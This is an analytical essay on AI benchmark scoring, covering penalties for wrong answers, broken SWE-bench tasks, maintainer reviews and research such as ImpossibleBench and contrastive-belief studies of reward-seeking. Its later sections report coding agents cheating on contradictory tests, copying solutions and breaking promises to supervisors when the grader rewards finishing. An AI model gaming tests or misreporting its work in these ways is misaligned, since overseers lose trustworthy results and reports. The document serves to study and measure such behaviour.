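Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks grade answers. Nine marked each answer either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge score answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing false statements under its scoring guide. The sample is small, though it includes some of the tests that developers cite most.

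OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

The older model answered 51 more questions in every hundred than the newer one but got only 2 more right, which is enough to win on accuracy alone. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the newer model would score −4 and the older one −51. OpenAI chose this pair to make its point, and the models differ in more than their willingness to guess. But the figures show that a model's accuracy score is little guide to how often it will mislead someone.

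### Whether grading is to blame

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they predict that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. On their account, grading explains only why later training fails to remove these errors. OpenAI acknowledges in its article that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

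Benchmark scores affect a model through its developers, who may keep whichever version scores highest or train on similar questions with the same all-or-nothing rule. Kalai and colleagues don't measure how strong this influence is. Testing it directly would mean training two copies of a model under different scoring rules and comparing their errors, but they rely on mathematics and the survey of benchmarks. OpenAI also has some interest in an explanation that puts part of the blame on tests the whole industry uses.

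Another reason for doubt is that developers all faced much the same benchmarks in 2025, but their models were not equally prone to guessing. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on difficult factual questions. When OpenAI's GPT-5 failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time and otherwise declined or was partly right. For Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, the figure was 26%. Ability may matter too. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that two models trained to reason before answering declined more often than two that were not, perhaps because reasoning helped them identify questions they couldn't answer.

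Jackson and colleagues told every model to answer only if it was confident and said that declining was better than being wrong, but GPT-5 guessed anyway. This fits the idea that training had made guessing a habit. It also suggests that stating a confidence threshold in the instructions will have little effect unless developers train their models to follow it.

### A year of penalties for wrong answers

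Jackson and colleagues work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and models must answer without searching the web. The score is

100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

so the penalty is 1 point and guessing pays only above 50% confidence. In November 2025 only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth, much as a silent agent could beat working ones on τ-bench's airline tasks. None of the real models came close to doing this, since even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions.

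The table compares two of those models with two from September 2026, using figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 63% | 19% | 18% | 43 |
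| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | 50% | 8% | 42% | 42 |

Errors therefore fell sharply in the first year of scoring them, but nearly two-thirds of OpenAI's improvement came from answering more questions correctly, and only the rest from guessing less. If GPT-6 Astra had guessed as readily as GPT-5, it would have been wrong on 30% of all questions instead of 19%. It still gave a wrong answer in 51% of the cases where it didn't give the correct one.

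Google's Gemini 4 Argon improved mainly by attempting fewer questions. Its accuracy was 5 points lower than that of the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so a ranking by accuracy would have placed it below that model. Its net score is level with GPT-6 Astra's, but this depends on the size of the penalty. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, Argon would score about 27 and Astra about 6. A lawyer looking up a statute might prefer the harsher penalty, while someone brainstorming might want none. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) makes a similar distinction between factual questions, where a model should never invent an answer, and programming, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

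Later results need more care because Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses a revised set of questions. It reports a best net score of 54 and a lowest hallucination rate (the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct) of 4%. Gemini 4 Argon had that 4% rate, but its rate on the old questions was 15%, so the change of questions probably explains most of the drop.

The hallucination rate is also a poor guide by itself. A model with 90 correct answers, 8 wrong and 2 declined has a rate of 80%, while one with 50 correct, 20 wrong and 30 declined has a rate of 40%, even though the second gives more wrong answers. A model can also get a very low rate by answering very few questions. Artificial Analysis at one point listed the tiny MiniCPM5-1B as the best model on this measure, with a rate of 1%.

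It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the scoring. Claude models were already relatively cautious when the benchmark appeared, so developers could evidently reduce guessing without it. Memorised answers probably do not explain the progress, because models did about equally well on public and private questions. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that a model can learn to say "I may be wrong" without getting any better at judging when it is. Such a hedge would not help a model on this benchmark, which counts a question as declined only if the model gives no answer.

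Kalai and colleagues' advice to change the main rankings has had some effect. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the benchmark 15% of the weight in its overall index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. If the index adds the percentages at those weights, the cautious model in the 100-question example would earn 11 of the 15 points and the guesser 7. Artificial Analysis has also made a version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks in the survey, that lets models decline to answer.

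Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that developers of the leading models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. A customer comparing products may therefore see mostly accuracy scores.

### Solving problems and understanding mathematics

A penalty for errors helps when people agree that correct answers are the goal, but mathematicians now disagree about that. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners published a protest in September 2026, days after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) accepts that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. But it calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and says that AI companies harm the subject by using such problems as a benchmark. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

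According to the declaration, a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. Companies now often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. If results arrive faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems will rise without a matching gain in understanding.

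This would be a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. Solving a problem used to indicate understanding because a person had to gain that understanding to solve it, but AI can supply the solution without that step. This can happen even if nobody cheats and every proof is correct. But the declaration includes no measurements of understanding, so the damage it describes is largely a forecast. It also says AI could speed up genuine mathematical study, depending on how the people in charge of it behave.

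Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that there is a crisis but refused to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He failed but learned a lot about sequences of numbers, which supports the declaration's point that people learn from working on a problem. But he objects that mathematicians don't all share one goal. Some solve problems to gain understanding, while others value understanding as a means of solving problems, so for them a solved problem is the goal itself rather than a proxy for it.

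Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen argues that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that mathematicians routinely build on theorems they haven't fully digested. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. On this view, a true result is worth having even if nobody yet understands why it is true. Nguyen works for one of the companies competing in AI, but the point about existing practice doesn't depend on who makes it.

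The other response, by the mathematician M. Levent Doğan, agrees that understanding matters most but finds the complaint about companies naive. Universities have long judged mathematicians by their publications and citations, and Doğan thinks it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Kerr made a similar complaint about universities in 1975. Doğan argues that the medallists had a rare chance to press for changes to those rewards and did not take it.

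## Coding agents graded by automated tests

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a project's files and runs programs. Programmers can check software by running it, so a benchmark for coding agents doesn't need voters or experts to mark each answer. The best-known benchmark has been SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable version of an earlier benchmark, from which engineers had removed many unfair tasks.

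### How hidden tests grade a repair

Each of the 500 tasks starts from a real fault in one of 12 open-source projects. In one, Django, a tool for building websites, searched its database for a user even when nobody had given a username. The model gets a description of the fault and the project's code from before it was fixed, and has to write a repair.

The benchmark then runs two sets of tests on the changed code. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other passes on the original code and should still pass, which checks that the repair hasn't broken something else. The model has no access to either set. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, so a model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80%.

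The score may be too high because the model saw the original repair during training or passed the tests without doing what the task asked. It may also be too low because the tests are so narrow that they reject correct repairs. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether 80% is too high or too low.

### Why OpenAI gave up on it

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most of these faults were tests that required one way of writing the repair or checked for things the task description never mentioned. For example, one task's tests required a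 function with a particular name that the description did not give.

That comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. The audit is more believable because OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had helped to create. However, OpenAI also had less to lose than some rivals, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history.

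OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. Each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI's model reproduced the Django repair from a short hint. This shows that the models had seen some of the material before, but not how often it helped them. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected.

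Narrow tests and remembered answers distort scores more in combination. If a test requires a name that nobody could guess, a model can pass mainly by remembering it. Suppose model A completes 400 of the 418 sound tasks and none of the 82 faulty ones, for a score of 80%. Model B completes only 385 sound tasks but remembers enough to pass 31 faulty ones, so it scores 83% and ranks higher despite being the weaker programmer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

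OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a benchmark with longer tasks and the same kind of grading. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers put the figure at 34.1%.

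If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the total. The agents found that 4.1% of all tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little and accept an incomplete repair. The model must therefore also have passed tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing well or by having seen the answer.

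OpenAI has not named another public benchmark as a direct replacement. It wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, rather than taking tasks from old projects.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Passing the tests is only part of a programmer's job. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes go in, also want code that other people can read and change later. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference between passing the tests and meeting maintainers' standards. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.

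METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written repairs without knowing who or what had written them. The repairs covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of their rejections of AI work therefore probably reflected changing standards or personal taste.

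On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have accepted their repairs on only about 21%. Dividing by the human rate of 68% raises the second figure to about 31%. METR calculates the remaining gap as 24 percentage points. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected repairs didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. This looks more like neglect than gaming, because nothing indicated that tidy code would affect the models' scores. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, compared with 51 for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers would have accepted hardly any more of its repairs. Much of the improvement came from repairs that passed the tests but were poorly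 written.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A human programmer normally gets comments from a maintainer and tries again, while each model had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. But METR also favoured the models by telling the maintainers to overlook the lack of new tests, which they would usually require. The gap seemed to widen over time, but the evidence for this was weak, and one of the three projects showed the opposite trend.

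An earlier METR study compared test results with reviews by METR's own staff, using one model and 18 much larger tasks. The later study is more reliable because actual maintainers did the reviews, but most of its repairs were small. The original human repairs changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the earlier study.

METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests reject good work. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 repairs, across 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and would have accepted a repair on only one task. But 27 tasks are too few to rule out a true rate of nearly 20%. OpenAI also concentrated on tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are likely to be most common. It counted a repair as correct if it worked, while the maintainers also considered how it was written.

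### Tests that no honest answer can pass

It is usually hard to tell whether a model passed a test honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any agent that passed had broken the rules.

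One set of 349 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 passed 76% of them when the researchers changed a single expected result in each task, and 54% when they added tests that contradicted each other. The lower figure is stronger evidence of cheating, because an agent facing one odd result might misunderstand what the task requires, but no ordinary repair can satisfy contradictory tests.

The cheating rate depended heavily on the task and the instructions. On short programming puzzles with one expected result changed, GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, the rate was 92% with a loosely worded instruction and 1% with a strict one. Strict wording helped less on the larger tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

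Letting agents hand a faulty task to a person also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. A call centre might get a similar benefit by letting staff refer hopeless cases without losing their bonus, but only if they didn't also refer difficult customers they could have helped.

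These percentages come from tasks with no honest solution, so they are not estimates of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks have one. They also do not show that cheating inflated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which hides its tests from agents. ImpossibleBench let agents see the tests, and when Zhong and colleagues hid them, cheating fell almost to zero. The agents also did worse on the original tasks, so hiding the tests has a drawback for developers who want useful code.

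Hidden tests do not remove every shortcut. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied existing solutions. Having another AI check the work catches only some of the cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, AI reviewers caught 86% to 89% of it on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger tasks.

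### Whether models learn to pursue the score

An agent that cheats on a test may have learned a narrow habit that worked in training, or a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Researchers call the general strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

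In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the models had no examples of AI behaviour to copy.

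Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it. The researchers repeated this with versions of o3 from early and late in one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
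|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the dishonesty. This is reassuring if the grader does reward honesty, but it also means that good behaviour in a test may last only while the model expects the grader to reward it, much as some telemarketers made more false claims when audits became rarer.

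The researchers found a similar pattern with harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. When the documents set those other parties against each other, the results changed much less between versions. If later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, these differences should have grown too.

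Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests gave further support. Training that led to cheating raised the grader's influence on a style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points in one open model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

The main weakness is that the evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks were also mostly short, and training on the documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model had not become a reward-seeker or that the documents had not influenced it properly.

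### How a habit can spread in training

Reinforcement learning can make a habit more common even if nobody meant to reward it. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. If each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the odds of thinking about the grader grow by a factor of 60/50, or 1.2, per round. After ten rounds, the model thinks about its grader in about 61% of its attempts.

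Training can strengthen a habit that accompanies success without causing it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer school mathematics questions and tracked features of its internal activity. Training tended to strengthen features that went together with correct answers at the start and weaken those that didn't, though the size of the change varied. The researchers did not need to know what the features meant, so the experiment supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that it produces reward-seeking.

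Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a broader mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked the framework against several training methods and models.

Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model makes 1,000 training attempts on one kind of task. A trick that works only on that task gets as much practice as the general habit of working out what the grader will reward. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each task-specific trick gets ten attempts' worth of practice, while the general habit still gets 1,000. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety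 can make reward-seeking prevail over task-specific tricks even when it starts out very rare.

But doing what the developer intended also works on every kind of task, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage where the grader makes mistakes, for example by accepting code that passes a poor test. Better tests should reduce the advantage, but they won't necessarily remove a habit the model has already learned, since a reward-seeker can score just as well on a perfect test.

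### Paying people to judge whole projects

The Remote Labor Index uses human judges instead of automated tests. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the judges decide whether the finished work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

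A person looking at finished work can notice faults that nobody thought to write a test for, and can accept an unexpected solution that a narrow test would reject. An agent that does nothing gets no credit, and remembering a function's name doesn't help if the result is useless.

But human judgement is slow and expensive. METR's four maintainers covered only 95 of the 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and reviewed only half of the human repairs to save time. Judges also disagree, as the maintainers showed when they rejected a third of those repairs. A polished appearance may sway judges too. To train on such verdicts, developers would probably need a reward model to imitate the judges, which brings back the problem of over-optimisation.

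The index's rise is strong evidence that progress on benchmarks is not only gaming. If agents had learned only to remember answers and exploit tests, their success on whole projects should not have risen 16-fold in 13 months. The index doesn't show how much of any particular coding score is genuine, because its projects differ from the tasks in coding benchmarks and a model can get better at both real work and shortcuts.

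Broken tasks can't explain the whole rise in SWE-bench Pro scores. Suppose 27.4% of the tasks are broken and the best model, which scored 80.3%, passed all of them. It must still have passed 73% of the sound tasks. Eight months earlier, the best model could have passed at most 32% of the sound tasks, even if it had failed every broken one. The success rate on sound tasks therefore more than doubled, although copied or remembered solutions could account for part of that increase.
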